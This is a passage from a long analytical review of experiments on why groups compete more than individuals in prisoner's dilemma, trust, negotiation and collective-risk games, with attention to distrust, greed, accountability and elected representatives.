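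The results by type of game are stronger evidence against distrust as the main cause. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, group members were no more suspicious than individuals (3.27 against 3.38), but they competed 26 percentage points more often. In the games with unequal power, group members were more suspicious by about a third of a point on the rating scale, but competed only 7 percentage points more often on average. If distrust were the main cause, the gap in competition should have been larger where the gap in distrust was larger. This is a single experiment, and the difference between the 26 points and the 7 could be due to chance. Still, if distrust was the main cause, it is hard to explain why groups in the ordinary game competed so much more than individuals without being more suspicious.

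A trust game provides better evidence for distrust. In this game, one side decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the recipient decides how much to send back. The sender has reason to fear exploitation, but the recipient does not, because the recipient moves last. *Trust between individuals and groups* (Kugler, Bornstein and colleagues, 2007) found that groups were less trusting senders than individuals but equally trustworthy recipients. If groups were greedier in every situation, they should have kept more of the money as recipients.

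In the trust game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, recipients know the other side has already taken a risk for them. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found that groups kept more than individuals in the dictator game, where the other side has done nothing for them. Groups may therefore be greedier towards opponents they feel they owe nothing. This would also fit the first experiment of 2005, in which a trustworthy opponent made groups more cooperative.

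The experiments support parts of Van Lange and Bergmann's theory. Groups seem capable of reciprocity, since they returned as much as individuals in the trust game and the review by Wildschut and colleagues found a smaller discontinuity effect against opponents who reciprocated. This is compatible with the theory if the difficulty is in starting reciprocity, which requires someone to trust first. The safe option partly tests the role of psychological safety, because it removed the risk of exploitation. Groups still competed more than individuals, so a lack of safety cannot be the whole explanation.

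Both the American and the Japanese groups cooperated about half the time in the laboratory, so Van Lange and Bergmann also go too far, at least for these experiments, when they describe cooperation between groups as rare. In the Hokkaido experiment, the gap between groups and individuals stayed about the same over ten rounds, so there was no sign that distrust builds up with experience. Ten rounds between strangers may be too few for distrust to build up, and the theory also concerns ethnic groups and nations with long histories of conflict.

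### What participants report about their motives

Wildschut and Insko also asked the students to rate five possible reasons for their choice on a scale from 1 to 7, after they had chosen but before they learned the result. Averaged over the five versions of the game, group members rated wanting to earn more than the other side 0.93 points higher than individuals did, wanting to earn as much as possible 0.68 points higher, and distrust 0.42 points higher.

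The researchers conclude that the wish to win is probably a key reason groups compete more than individuals. In their statistical model, group members' stronger wish to win accounts for about 11 percentage points of extra competition, the entire average gap between groups and individuals. They treat this as support for greed-based explanations, although the wish to win is a separate motive from greed.

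The model also included only one motive. Wildschut and Insko chose the wish to win because it was the only motive that followed the same pattern as competition, both between groups and individuals and across levels of power. But the wish to earn as much as possible correlated more strongly with competing (0.51, against 0.43 for the wish to win), and group members scored higher on it too. A model that used this motive instead might also have explained much of the gap.

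Of these three motives, distrust had the weakest correlation with competing, at 0.37, but the questionnaire also measured it least reliably. Random error in a scale makes its correlations look smaller than they are. The usual correction for this would raise the correlation to about 0.46 for distrust and about 0.50 for winning, so the two would differ little.

In a 2015 experiment, Wildschut and colleagues asked participants about the same five reasons. Group members again scored higher than individuals on wanting to win and on distrust, but this time not significantly higher on wanting to earn as much as possible. Individuals cared more about maximising joint earnings and about equality, which fits the claim that people have more empathy for a single opponent. Opponents in that experiment saw and heard each other over a video link. In the Southampton experiment published in 2025, where opponents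 had no contact, the corresponding differences were smaller and not statistically reliable.

Distrust also does not explain where competition was highest in 2015. Among participants who expected to discuss their choices afterwards, group members scored 0.29 points higher on distrust than individuals and competed 36 percentage points more often. Among those who expected to stay anonymous, group members scored 0.46 points higher on distrust and competed 9 percentage points more often. The two distrust gaps did not differ reliably, but they provide no evidence that fear caused the extra competition in groups whose members expected to answer to one another.

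People gave all these ratings after making their choice, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Someone who wanted to take advantage of a stranger may prefer to write that the stranger seemed untrustworthy. The wording also differed in the 2025 paper, where individuals rated a statement about maximising "my earnings" and group members rated one about "my group's earnings". The second sounds less selfish, so people may admit to it more readily even if the motive is equally strong.

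Wildschut and Insko acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, and recommend experiments that test the causal steps directly. Offering players a safe way to withdraw tests the role of fear, because frightened players then have a better option than competing. The 1993 experiment therefore deserves more weight than the questionnaires in judging whether fear is the whole explanation, but it is less useful for judging whether the remaining competition comes from greed or from the wish to win.

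## How discussion inside a group favours competition

If fear is not the whole explanation, calling the rest greed doesn't explain why groups would be greedier than individuals from the same pool of students. Insko and Schopler propose that the difference comes from shared self-interest. Group members all have a stake in their own side's payoff, and they can encourage one another to pursue it.

In *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) describe how group members can give each other social support for acting selfishly on the group's behalf. A lone baker who thinks of breaking the Sunday agreement has nobody to tell her that it would be all right. In a family of three, the son can propose opening, his sister can mention the rent, and their mother can add that the neighbours would do the same. Each can also justify agreeing as a way to help the other two,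 who would get two thirds of the extra takings.

Support of this kind makes it easier for members to do what they already wanted, whereas an ingroup-favouring norm can lead members to compete when they would rather not. Three people who all want to cooperate will do so if only support matters, but if the norm matters, they may all compete because each thinks the other two expect it.

### What members think their own side wants

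Wildschut, Insko and Gaertner (2002), in *Intragroup social influence and intergroup competition*, examined how a group influences its own members. Wildschut and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants sat in separate rooms and chose individually in a prisoner's dilemma between two groups. As in the 2015 experiment with women in cubicles, only some expected to discuss their choices with their group afterwards, and those participants competed more. Nobody had yet encouraged them to compete, so the prospect of their group's reaction was enough to make them more competitive.

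After the game in the 2015 experiment, the researchers asked each participant which choice she thought the other two people on her side had wanted her to make. Among group members, 55 per cent of those who expected a discussion and 50 per cent of those who expected anonymity thought the others wanted them to compete. Among individuals, the figures were 14 and 22 per cent. The prospect of a discussion hardly changed what group members believed their side wanted, but it nearly doubled their rate of competing. This looks more like the effect of a norm than of mutual support, because the members never spoke to one another.

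Group members also seem to have misjudged one another. On average, those who expected anonymity guessed that 57 per cent of the others on their side had competed, but only 26 per cent of members expecting anonymity had done so. Individuals overestimated too, but they had no reason to care. A frank conversation might have shown some groups that their members were more cooperative than they thought. However, participants gave these estimates after making their own choices, and those who had competed may have liked to think that others had done the same.

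### Who can see how a member voted

In most group experiments, the other side learns what a group chose but not which members wanted it. Kugler and colleagues describe the hypothesis that this makes it easier for members to propose selfish choices. A lone player expects the opponent to hold her responsible, while a group member can hide behind a joint decision. If the group decides by majority vote, nobody can trace the result to any one person, which gives every member a "shield of anonymity".

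In *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995) told some group members that the other group would learn how each of them had voted. These members competed less and cooperated more than members whose votes would stay hidden. The researchers discuss several interpretations. Members may have felt ashamed to exploit people who would know what they had done, or they may only have wanted to avoid an unpleasant encounter afterwards.

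Whether openness makes a group more cooperative thus seems to depend on who finds out what its members chose. Members competed less when the other group would learn their votes and more when their own group would discuss their choices. Fewer of the bakers' family might vote for Sunday opening if the neighbours could find out who had voted for it, and more might if only the family could find out.

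The effect can occur even when group members are not anonymous to the other side. In the 2015 experiment, group members competed more than individuals even though each had talked over a video link to the person her choice would affect.

Schopler and colleagues also examined what the two sides said to each other, and found more statements of distrust and of greed between groups than between individuals. This supports both motives, and it avoids one weakness of the questionnaires, in which people explained a choice they had already made. But people bargaining with an opponent may not say what they think, and a threat to compete can be a tactic.

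### How one member can sway the other two

Encouragement might make a group competitive even if most of its members would rather cooperate. In *Group vs Individual Performance in Mixed-Motive Situations*, Morgan and Tindale (2002) had groups of three and individuals reach an agreement with an opponent through integrative bargaining, in which both sides can gain if each gives way on the points it cares about least. Each side could then keep or break the agreement, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Groups earned more points than individuals in the bargaining, but they were also more likely to break the agreement (the usual discontinuity effect), even when the bargaining task had been cooperative.

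According to the University of Oregon's *Quick review of main points*, Insko and colleagues found in 1994 that groups made cooperative agreements as often as individuals did but were less likely to honour them. This suggests that groups compete more even though they see what they could gain by cooperating.

Morgan and Tindale attribute their result to group members' shared motives for breaking the agreement. In *Group Decision-Making from an Evolutionary/Adaptationist Perspective*, Tindale and Kameda (2017) explain that sharing matters because whoever can appeal to an idea that everyone in the group already accepts has an advantage. For example, one member who has solved a mathematics problem can convince the others because they all accept the rules of mathematics. In another experiment, a minority who opposed the death penalty could win people over with arguments from the group's common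 religious background.

When a group deals with outsiders, its members share the idea that the group should protect and advance itself. The daughter who wants to open on Sundays can say that the family needs the money, and nobody will dispute that this is a good reason. The son who wants to stay shut has to argue that the neighbours deserve fair treatment or can be trusted, and his family may accept neither argument. Tindale and Kameda cite experiments from 2006 in which factions that favoured competing, whether majorities or minorities, had considerably more influence on discussion than equally large factions that favoured cooperating.

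A calculation with illustrative rates shows how much this asymmetry can matter. Suppose each of three members favours competing with probability 0.4 before they talk. Two members who favour competing prevail over the third in 91 per cent of cases, but two who favour cooperating prevail in only 48 per cent. A lone member who wants to compete therefore gets her way 52 per cent of the time.

| Members who favour competing | Share of groups | Competes under strict majority rule | Competes with unequal persuasion |
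|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | Never | Never |
| One | 43.2% | Never | 52% of the time |
| Two | 28.8% | Always | 91% of the time |
| Three | 6.4% | Always | Always |
| All groups | 100% | 35% | 55% |

The last figure is 0.432 × 0.52 + 0.288 × 0.91 + 0.064, or about 0.55. Under strict majority rule, groups would compete less often than their members would separately, 35 per cent of the time instead of 40, because a view that most people reject usually loses the vote. Majority voting therefore cannot produce the discontinuity effect by itself when most people start out wanting to cooperate. The rise from 35 to 55 per cent comes entirely from groups with one member who wants to compete, which add 22.5 percentage points. Groups with two such members subtract 2.6 points, because they no longer always compete as they would under majority rule.

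The calculation assumes that unanimous groups do what their members want and that members make up their minds independently, with the same probability of favouring competition. Members of real families and boards probably think more alike than this, so fewer groups would be divided and persuasion would change fewer decisions. If all three members always agreed from the start, their group would compete 40 per cent of the time, the same as a lone member. The calculation also keeps the persuasion rates fixed, although a member who wants to compete may find it harder to convince the others when the opponent has just cooperated for five rounds in a row.

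Such persuasion may explain only part of the gap between groups and individuals in the experiments. As a rough estimate, suppose that members of the Hokkaido groups began each discussion with the same leaning as the lone players, who competed 26 per cent of the time. With the persuasion rates above, the groups would compete 38 per cent of the time. They actually competed 50 per cent of the time, so persuasion would account for about half the gap. It would account for less of the gap in the American averages, where lone players competed 15 per cent of the time and groups 51 per cent. Persuasion at the same rates would bring groups of three only to 22 per cent. Even if one competitive member *always* won over the other two, the figure would reach only 1 − 0.85³, or 39 per cent.

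Swaying undecided or reluctant members is therefore unlikely to fully explain why groups competed more in the American experiments. Either members already lean further towards competing before the discussion, perhaps because they know they face another group, or the discussion produces reasons for competing that none of them had thought of alone.

Discussion can also favour cooperation. Hopthrow and Hulbert (2005), in *The Effect of Group Decision Making on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, call it a robust finding that people make more cooperative choices after a group discussion of the dilemma they face. In those experiments, the people who would lose by a selfish choice take part in the discussion, whereas outsiders are absent when a group discusses how to deal with them. Discussion may favour whatever is good for the people taking part, which means cooperation when they face a dilemma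 among themselves and often competition when they face outsiders.

### Whether groups simply understand the game better

Economists have tended to give a less sinister explanation. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012), a survey, concludes that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices standard game theory predicts. Behind this view, according to a column on Naked Capitalism (2019), is usually the assumption that members who talk help one another recognise the strategy that earns the most. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that strategy is to compete. A lone player who cooperates may not have worked this out, but in a group only one member has to work it out and tell the others.

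Unequal persuasion fits this account too. Competing is the dominant choice, so a member who favours it can prove that it gives a higher payoff, much as she could prove the answer to a mathematics problem. But in the 2006 experiments that Tindale and Kameda cite, groups were more inclined to compete even in a game where competing was not dominant, so no member could have proved that it was always the better choice. A member could still have argued that competing would be better against an opponent who was likely to compete, so the result weakens the explanation based on understanding without refuting it.

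Tindale and Kameda also describe later work in which groups were more likely than individuals to choose the unethical option in an ethical dilemma. In a business case, majorities that favoured the less ethical options were again more influential than comparable majorities that favoured the more ethical ones. These groups do not seem to have discovered a correct answer, unless "correct" just means profitable for the group.

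Part of the disagreement comes from the word "rational". As Kugler and colleagues point out, traditional game theory assumes that players calculate flawlessly and care only about their own material payoff. A group could move closer to the theory's predictions by calculating better, or by calculating no better than an individual but caring less about the other side, which is roughly what the greed explanation claims. The finding that groups behave more as the theory predicts is consistent with both possibilities.

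Research on decisions without an opponent gives the understanding account some independent support. In the studies Kugler and colleagues review, groups made fewer errors than individuals in choices about risk, and larger groups made fewer still. Discussion also reduced overconfidence by 24 per cent in one experiment. But groups were worse than individuals at abandoning a failing project they had already spent money on, and an irrelevant third option distorted their choices between job candidates more than it did individuals' choices. Groups seem to do best where one member can demonstrate the right answer. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma may be such a case, at least for members who care only about money.

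In a 2007 review, Wildschut and Insko judged that explanations based on fear and greed fit the evidence better than those based on group reasoning, though they thought a complete account was still missing. They were not neutral, having spent years working on fear and greed, but they had some good arguments.

Distrust makes a rival group's promises less credible, and greed makes a group readier to exploit a promise it does believe. Both would help to explain why the 2003 review found a larger discontinuity effect when participants could communicate freely with the other side. The finding is also some evidence against the idea that lone players cooperate only because they have nobody to think the game through with, since talking to the opponent might then have been expected to narrow the gap between groups and individuals. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an opponent is the person least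 likely to point out the advantages of cheating.

Experiments without discussion inside the group are a bigger problem for the understanding account. The Southampton students who believed that a majority vote would bind them competed more than individuals, even though they never talked to each other. So did the group members in 2015 who expected to explain their choices later. Schopler and colleagues reduced competition in 1995 by identifying members' votes to the other group, which didn't change the payoffs that members had to understand. In the trust game, where a selfish recipient should send nothing back, groups returned as much as individuals.

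People who attribute the effect to better reasoning in groups can reply that these results show only that it can occur without discussion. Discussion that has to end in agreement may still add to the effect, as the 1988 experiment by Insko and colleagues suggests. A second reply is that the 39 per cent limit calculated above applies only if members do no more than pass on a conclusion that one of them had already reached, whereas three people may work out together what none of them would have seen alone.

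In repeated games, the gap between groups and individuals is smaller against opponents who reciprocate, and Cooper and Kagel's teams, whose discussions were recorded, ended up more cooperative than individuals. Greed alone would not predict this. Groups also seem to consider what they lose by competing. In the 2008 experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the wish to finish ahead made groups compete less when it conflicted with earning as much as possible.

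The two explanations are compatible, since shared self-interest concerns what a group's members want and understanding concerns how well they pursue it. A greedy group should compete in a single round, and understanding the game better will make it more certain of that choice. Over many rounds against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, a greedy group should cooperate if it understands the game, but will keep competing if its members just urge each other to take what they can get now.

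## Leaders who must answer to their group, and leaders who need not

A group can influence a decision without taking part in it. If a family that runs a bakery lets the eldest daughter decide whether to open on Sundays, the others don't debate it or vote, but she may still imagine what her brother will say about her choice. Firms, unions and states often deal with one another through representatives like her, so it matters whether one person deciding for a group behaves like a group or like an individual.

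Pinter and colleagues found that accountable leaders compete more than individuals, so the discontinuity effect does not require members to decide together. Their second experiment included unaccountable leaders and took into account how prone leaders were to guilt. Among leaders highly prone to guilt, the unaccountable ones competed less than the accountable ones and did not differ significantly from individuals.

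According to *Empathy, Guilt Proneness, and Gender*, people prone to guilt can feel guilty even about a transgression that stays private. In a typical questionnaire, people imagine that a colleague is blamed for a mistake they made, and rate how likely they would be to feel unhappy and want to put it right. This matters for unaccountable leaders because they can exploit the other side without anyone in their own group asking about it.

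Pinter and colleagues reason that a leader who must answer to her group feels pressure to benefit it, while a leader who need not feels pressure to follow the usual norm of cooperating with other people. But people have little reason to follow a norm in private unless they would feel guilty about breaking it. In the 2005 experiment by Insko and colleagues, guilt seemed to have the opposite effect: when both sides belonged to the same category, the extra competition in groups was larger among people prone to guilt. The two fit together if guilt-prone people feel most strongly about whoever they think they owe something, which may be their own side if they have to answer to it and the opponent if they don't.

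The evidence does not establish that freeing a leader from accountability is enough to make her cooperative. The researchers could not assign guilt proneness at random, and leaders who are prone to guilt may differ from others in many ways. A non-significant difference from individuals also does not rule out a small one. However, the players with a silent partner in Cooper and Kagel's experiment started out about as cooperative as individuals, even though nobody had selected them for guilt proneness. Representing a group also brings difficulties besides accountability. Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues found in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (2017) that representatives cope worse than individuals when errors distort the moves.

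### What an audience enforces

Wildschut and colleagues attribute the effect of accountability to the norm of favouring the ingroup, which they treat as a moral code separate from fairness between individuals. The code is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which Polemarchus argues that justice means doing good to friends and harm to enemies. Under this code, a daughter who keeps the family bakery closed for the neighbours' sake may seem disloyal to her family, while a baker with only himself to consider would just seem kind.

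A group can approve or disapprove of a decision only if it learns what the decision was. Accountability should therefore increase competition between groups. Between individuals, it should not increase competition and might even reduce it, because the norm there is fairness. Earlier experiments varied accountability only in interactions between groups. The 2015 experiment with 236 women in cubicles also varied it in interactions between individuals. Each participant decided only for herself, so none was a leader, but the experiment isolates the effect of expecting to explain a choice.

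| | Competed, expecting a discussion | Competed, expecting anonymity | Thought their side wanted competition, expecting a discussion | Thought their side wanted competition, expecting anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 14% | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Group members | 50% | 26% | 55% | 50% |

The main evidence that accountability enlarges the discontinuity effect is that the gap was 36 percentage points when a discussion was expected and 9 points when none was. The difference of 27 points has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so the experiment is much better evidence of the direction of accountability's effect than of its size.

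The number of observations is also puzzling. Two women who have just talked to each other do not choose independently, so the researchers say they averaged each pair's choices and treated the pair as one observation. The 236 women should therefore give 118 observations. In a test comparing four conditions, the degrees of freedom should equal the number of observations minus four, which is 114. The paper reports 133, which implies 137 observations. Its other tests also imply 137, so this is not a single misprint. Either 274 women took part, or the analysis counted some women singly. Counting 99 pairs and 38 single women would give both 236 people and 137 observations. Wildschut and colleagues do not explain the difference.

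This matters because the main result is close to the conventional threshold, which requires that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5 per cent of the time. The reported figure is 4.1 per cent, but with the same averages and spread and only 118 observations, it would be about 6 per cent. Wildschut and colleagues report in a footnote that a second analysis, which treated each woman as an observation and allowed for the link within pairs, gave 8.5 per cent. The 36-point gap among women who expected a discussion and the rise from 26 to 50 per cent among group members are much more secure, and both would still meet the threshold with 118 observations.

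A pair scored 0 if both women cooperated, 0.5 if only one did, and 1 if both competed. Among group members who expected a discussion, the published average and standard deviation were both 0.50, which is possible only if hardly any pair scored 0.5. So in about half the pairs both women cooperated, in about half both competed, and almost nobody exploited her opponent. The women had talked for a minute over a video link before choosing, and may have been able to tell what their opponents would do.

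The researchers recruited only women because women outnumbered men about eight to one in the university's volunteer pool, and mixed sessions would have added random variation. They knew of no systematic evidence that men and women respond differently to accountability. But the figures may not hold for men, since groups of women responded more strongly than groups of men to a severe conflict of interest in the 2001 experiment by Schopler and colleagues.

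### How beliefs about the group might produce the effect

Expecting a discussion made group members compete more but did little to change what they thought their side wanted. Wildschut and colleagues suggest that being in a group leads people to believe their side wants competition, and that accountability determines how much this belief affects their behavior.

They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Being in a group raised the share of women who thought their side wanted competition by about 35 percentage points, averaged over the two conditions. Among women who expected a discussion, pairs who both held this belief competed 53 points more often than pairs in which neither did. Among those who expected anonymity, the difference was 19 points and not statistically reliable. Multiplying the two steps gives about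 18 points of extra competition when women expected a discussion (0.35 × 0.53) and about 6 when they didn't. So the belief would account for about half of the 36-point gap.

The researchers had also asked each woman how many of the others on her side she thought had competed. This estimate predicted her own choice about equally well whether or not she expected a discussion. Accountability therefore made a woman's choice depend more on what she thought her side would approve of, but not more on what she thought the others would do. The norm explanation predicts this, because someone who fears disapproval needs to know what the people judging her want, and how they act themselves is only a clue to that.

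The 18-point estimate warrants caution. The women stated their beliefs after they had chosen. A woman who has just competed and expects to be questioned about it has a reason to tell herself that the others wanted it, so the stronger link in that condition could run from the choice to the belief. When the researchers analysed six possible intermediate steps together, the estimate also fell from 18 points to 8 and was no longer reliable by the usual standard. They suspect it fell because the six measures overlap, which is plausible, but that overlap would mean the data cannot show how much the norm contributes by itself. A participant's concern for joint earnings predicted her choice much better than the norm did, but it did so about equally with and without an audience, so it cannot explain why the audience mattered.

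Accountability made no difference among individuals, although Wildschut and colleagues had expected it to reduce competition. They suggest that it may have enforced two opposing norms, fairness and the Western expectation that people look after themselves. A simpler explanation is that the individuals had little reason to care about answering to the people they expected to meet, who were only other participants in the experiment and had no stake in their choices. The result is therefore weak evidence of how someone would behave if she had to answer to a person who cared whether she was fair.

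An audience outside the group may instead restrain people. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* reports research on decisions to shoot at suspected terrorists when enemy civilians might die. Participants acted more cautiously if they felt accountable to an external judge or expected to feel ashamed. This agrees with the 1995 finding by Schopler and colleagues that group members compete less when the other group will learn how they voted. Expecting to feel guilty did not have a similar effect, which fits less well with the role guilt played for unaccountable leaders. But participants in the shooting task were already reluctant to fire, so guilt had little room to restrain them further.

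### Whether pleasing the group is just good sense

Wildschut and colleagues raise an objection to their own explanation. Someone who controls other people's earnings and will have to face them afterwards has a selfish reason to look after their interests, because she wants their approval and wants to avoid their anger. Her behavior could then be explained without a separate moral code.

They reply that the two are hard to tell apart, because sensible arrangements can turn into norms. They borrow an example from the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, in which a wife likes dancing and her husband prefers the cinema. At first the couple take turns because that suits them both best, but in time each may come to feel that the other is owed a turn. This is a fair point about where norms come from, but it doesn't show that the women in the cubicles were following one.

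If anything, the results seem to favour the objection. A person who really believed she had a duty to her group should have acted on it in private too, but group members who expected anonymity did not compete reliably more than individuals. However, the 9-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the study could have missed a moderate sense of duty. The accountable women also had little apparent reason to be prudent, since the worst they could expect was an awkward conversation with two strangers.

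In bargaining, pleasing a group is different from benefiting it. *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) describes an experiment by Adelberg and Batson in which accountable representatives tended to divide resources by the rule they thought their group would like, instead of the rule that would have helped it most. This is rational for representatives who want approval, but they may misjudge what their group would like. In work by Gruder, representatives thought the people behind them cared much more about winning than they themselves did. Benton and Druckman told some representatives to cooperate, told others to compete, and gave the rest no instructions. Those without instructions bargained much like those told to compete.

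A firm that sends someone to negotiate without saying how may therefore get a tougher negotiator than it wants, and a worse deal. In an experiment by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, highly accountable negotiators made more threats, took more fixed positions, and reached agreements worth less to the two sides than other negotiators did, even though the task allowed both sides to gain.

### When answering to one's side encourages cooperation

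Nearly all this bargaining research came from the United States. Gelfand and Realo argued that accountability makes people do whatever they think their own side considers proper, so it does not always lead to competition. In societies or families that value harmony, it may lead to cooperation.

In the main experiment, 102 American students, 66 white and 36 Asian American, negotiated the terms of an advertisement. Each was told that they represented another student, the "manager". On two of the four terms, one side's gain was the other's loss, while the other two left room for both to gain. The accountable negotiators expected to write a page justifying the deal, after which the manager would assess them and decide how many of their earned lottery tickets they could keep. The others expected the deal to stay confidential and the tickets to be split equally.

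Gelfand and Realo measured collectivism, the degree to which people see themselves as bound up with others, with a 16-statement questionnaire. In accountable negotiations, more collectivist pairs were more willing to make concessions, described their own behaviour as more cooperative and earned more points. In unaccountable negotiations, more collectivist pairs scored lower on all three measures. Gelfand and Realo suggest that removing the audience frees people from the demands of their upbringing, so individualists become more accommodating and collectivists less so. If they are right, following the common advice to shield negotiators from scrutiny would help individualists but hurt collectivists.

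In a second study, 109 American and Estonian students read about a similar negotiation and rated how cooperative they expected it to be. Their ratings followed the same pattern. The Estonians were no more collectivist than the Americans, so both studies are better evidence about differences between people than about differences between countries.

This finding is limited by the fact that negotiators in the main experiment always faced someone of their own sex and ethnic background. Gelfand and Realo recognised that collectivists might follow a different norm with outsiders, and later research supported them. *Culture and accountability in negotiation*, by Liu, Friedman and Hong, reports two studies with Chinese and American participants in which accountability had the predicted effect only when the other negotiator belonged to the participant's ingroup. So accountability may encourage collectivist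 representatives to cooperate with people they see as members of their ingroup, but there is little reason to expect this when they deal with a rival group.

The bargaining task also differs from a prisoner's dilemma, because a negotiator who concedes too little risks ending up without a deal. Participants in Gelfand and Realo's two studies also could not break an agreement after making it. Still, the results show that accountability does not inherently make representatives competitive, and that much depends on what they believe their group expects.

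### Representatives who can lose an election

In all these experiments, the experimenter assigned the representatives their role, and their group could at most criticise them or reduce their reward. Voters can also replace a representative, so they can select people already inclined to act as they want. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, using a game modelled on climate negotiations.

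In the basic version of this "collective-risk" game, six people start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, everyone puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, all six keep whatever they have not paid in. If it falls short, they have a 90 per cent chance of losing that money. If everyone contributes the fair share of €20, each person keeps €20.

A selfish player can do better than this, as long as the others make up the difference. If one player pays nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying €24 each. They keep €16 and the selfish player keeps €40. This is unfair, but it is much better for the five than giving up, because a player who pays nothing in a group that fails has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, worth €4 on average. If two players pay nothing, the other four must pay €30 each and keep €10, which is still better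 than giving up. If three pay nothing, the other three would have to pay their full €40, so they would do better to give up.

The researchers compared 15 groups of six individuals, 15 groups of 18 individuals and 15 groups of six representatives, using 630 students. Each representative acted for a "country" of three people and had €120 to draw on. The six countries shared a target of €360. Every group played the game three times. The computer chose the first representatives at random. After the first and second games, the members of each country could re-elect their representative or vote in someone else, and in most sessions they first wrote short pledges about how they would play.

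In the first game, before any votes, chance decided who represented whom. Relative to the target, the representatives contributed less than the six individuals did. Only a third of their groups reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of the groups of individuals. With 15 groups in each condition, the difference in success could easily be due to chance, but the difference in contributions was statistically reliable. Milinski and colleagues attribute the lower contributions to the role of representative. Every representative was watched by the others, so the experiment cannot show whether responsibility for them was enough or whether being watched also mattered.

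The voters then made matters worse by favouring selfish representatives. Representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed less than those who lost their place. After the second game this difference was only a tendency, but candidates who pledged to be selfish were now significantly over-represented among the winners. People mostly voted for candidates whose pledges matched their own. Those who pledged to be selfish gave 71 per cent of their votes to selfish candidates, and those who pledged to be fair gave 79 per cent to fair ones. Candidates generally kept their pledges, and selfish representatives who won re-election were selfish again in the next game in 34 of 42 cases.

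Groups do not always want leaders of this kind. Krakovsky (2012) describes research at Stanford by Becky Schaumberg and Francis Flynn, in which groups of strangers tended to see guilt-prone people as leaders because such people seemed to feel responsible for others. But those groups were not choosing someone to deal with outsiders, and the same quality may look like weakness in a negotiator unless she feels responsible only for her own side.

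### How selfish representatives got others to contribute

The groups became more successful, although they should have failed more and more often if selfishness had simply spread. Milinski and colleagues counted players as selfish if they paid less than the fair share over a whole game, and as fair otherwise. The table shows the number of groups, out of 15, in which the fair players paid enough extra to cover all that the selfish players left unpaid.

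| | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Eighteen individuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |

In all three kinds of group, fair players contributed more from one game to the next, while selfish players' contributions did not rise significantly, so the selfish players' advantage grew. The researchers call this extortion, in a technical sense that involves no explicit threat. From game to game, an extortioner consistently earns more than the others while leaving them better off making up the shortfall than letting the group fail.

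Suppose, for example, that one of six individuals, the extortioner, always pays half of what the other five paid on average in the previous round. If the others pay more, so does the extortioner. Ignoring the small effect of the first round, the group reaches €120 when the others pay about €21.80 each and the extortioner pays €10.90. The extortioner ends up with about €29 and everyone else with about €18. The others cannot change the ratio of the payments, so they can only choose between an unequal success and a failure in which nearly everyone loses.

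Milinski and colleagues proved that strategies of this type exist for the collective-risk game. They did not test whether the students used that exact rule, but looked for the three characteristics of extortion, which selfish players had on the whole. The selfish representatives still contributed, and they gave more towards the end of a game than at the beginning, which helped their groups reach the target.

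It is less certain that the selfish players *caused* the others to pay more. A group with selfish members can reach its target only if somebody pays extra, so every successful group of this kind had members who did. Comparing groups gives better evidence. In the third game, groups with larger shortfalls also had larger extra payments, whether the players were six individuals or six representatives. But the students also had more experience by then, and may just have learned that failing was expensive. Only one of the 135 games had no selfish players, which is too few for a comparison.

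Selfish players earned more than fair ones in every game, and the earnings of both rose from the first game to the third. In the Max Planck Society's *Voters prefer to be represented by extortioners*, Jochem Marotzke, one of the researchers, says that they were all winners, though the unfair representatives and their compatriots won much more. That is true compared with the first game or with failure, but groups with representatives earned less on average than six individuals playing for themselves. Groups with representatives tended to reach the target more often than groups of 18 individuals in the second and third games, so if 18 people have to share a burden, sending six representatives may be better than having everyone decide separately.

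The collective-risk game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. A selfish representative needs the others to cooperate and gains nothing if they stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a side earns more in any single round by competing, whatever the other side does.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortionate or a generous opponent in repeated play. The extortioners earned more than each person they faced but less than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even when refusing lowered their own earnings. Milinski and colleagues suggest that people tolerated extortion in the climate game because resisting it would have put everything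 they had at risk, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they lose fairly little by resisting.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, also found that success depends on the game. Their participants tried to extort more from their opponents, but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium, so that neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. In other games, the attempt caused cooperation to break down. The bakers might therefore send their most stubborn daughter to a meeting about a shared drain that will flood every cellar on the street unless the neighbours pay to repair it. She would be a poor choice for the talks about Sundays, because the neighbours can respond by opening on Sundays too.

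## Representatives and groups when moves or outcomes are uncertain

One Sunday, an assistant at the neighbours' bakery misreads the rota and opens the shop. The eldest daughter, who decides for her own family, sees customers going in and has to guess whether the neighbours have broken the agreement. Researchers use the term noise for errors that make a move turn out differently from what the player intended. Most experiments on the discontinuity effect exclude noise, so a side that sees its opponent compete can be sure that the opponent meant to.

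In 2017, Reinders Folmer and colleagues tested how representatives cope with noise. In each round, 294 students in Amsterdam received ten coins each and could give any number to a partner. A coin was worth 50 cents to its owner and €1 to the partner, so two players would earn €10 each if both gave everything and €5 each if both kept everything. The stakes were low, because the students believed their earnings would only buy chances in a raffle for a €15 book token. They played 35 rounds without knowing how many there would be.

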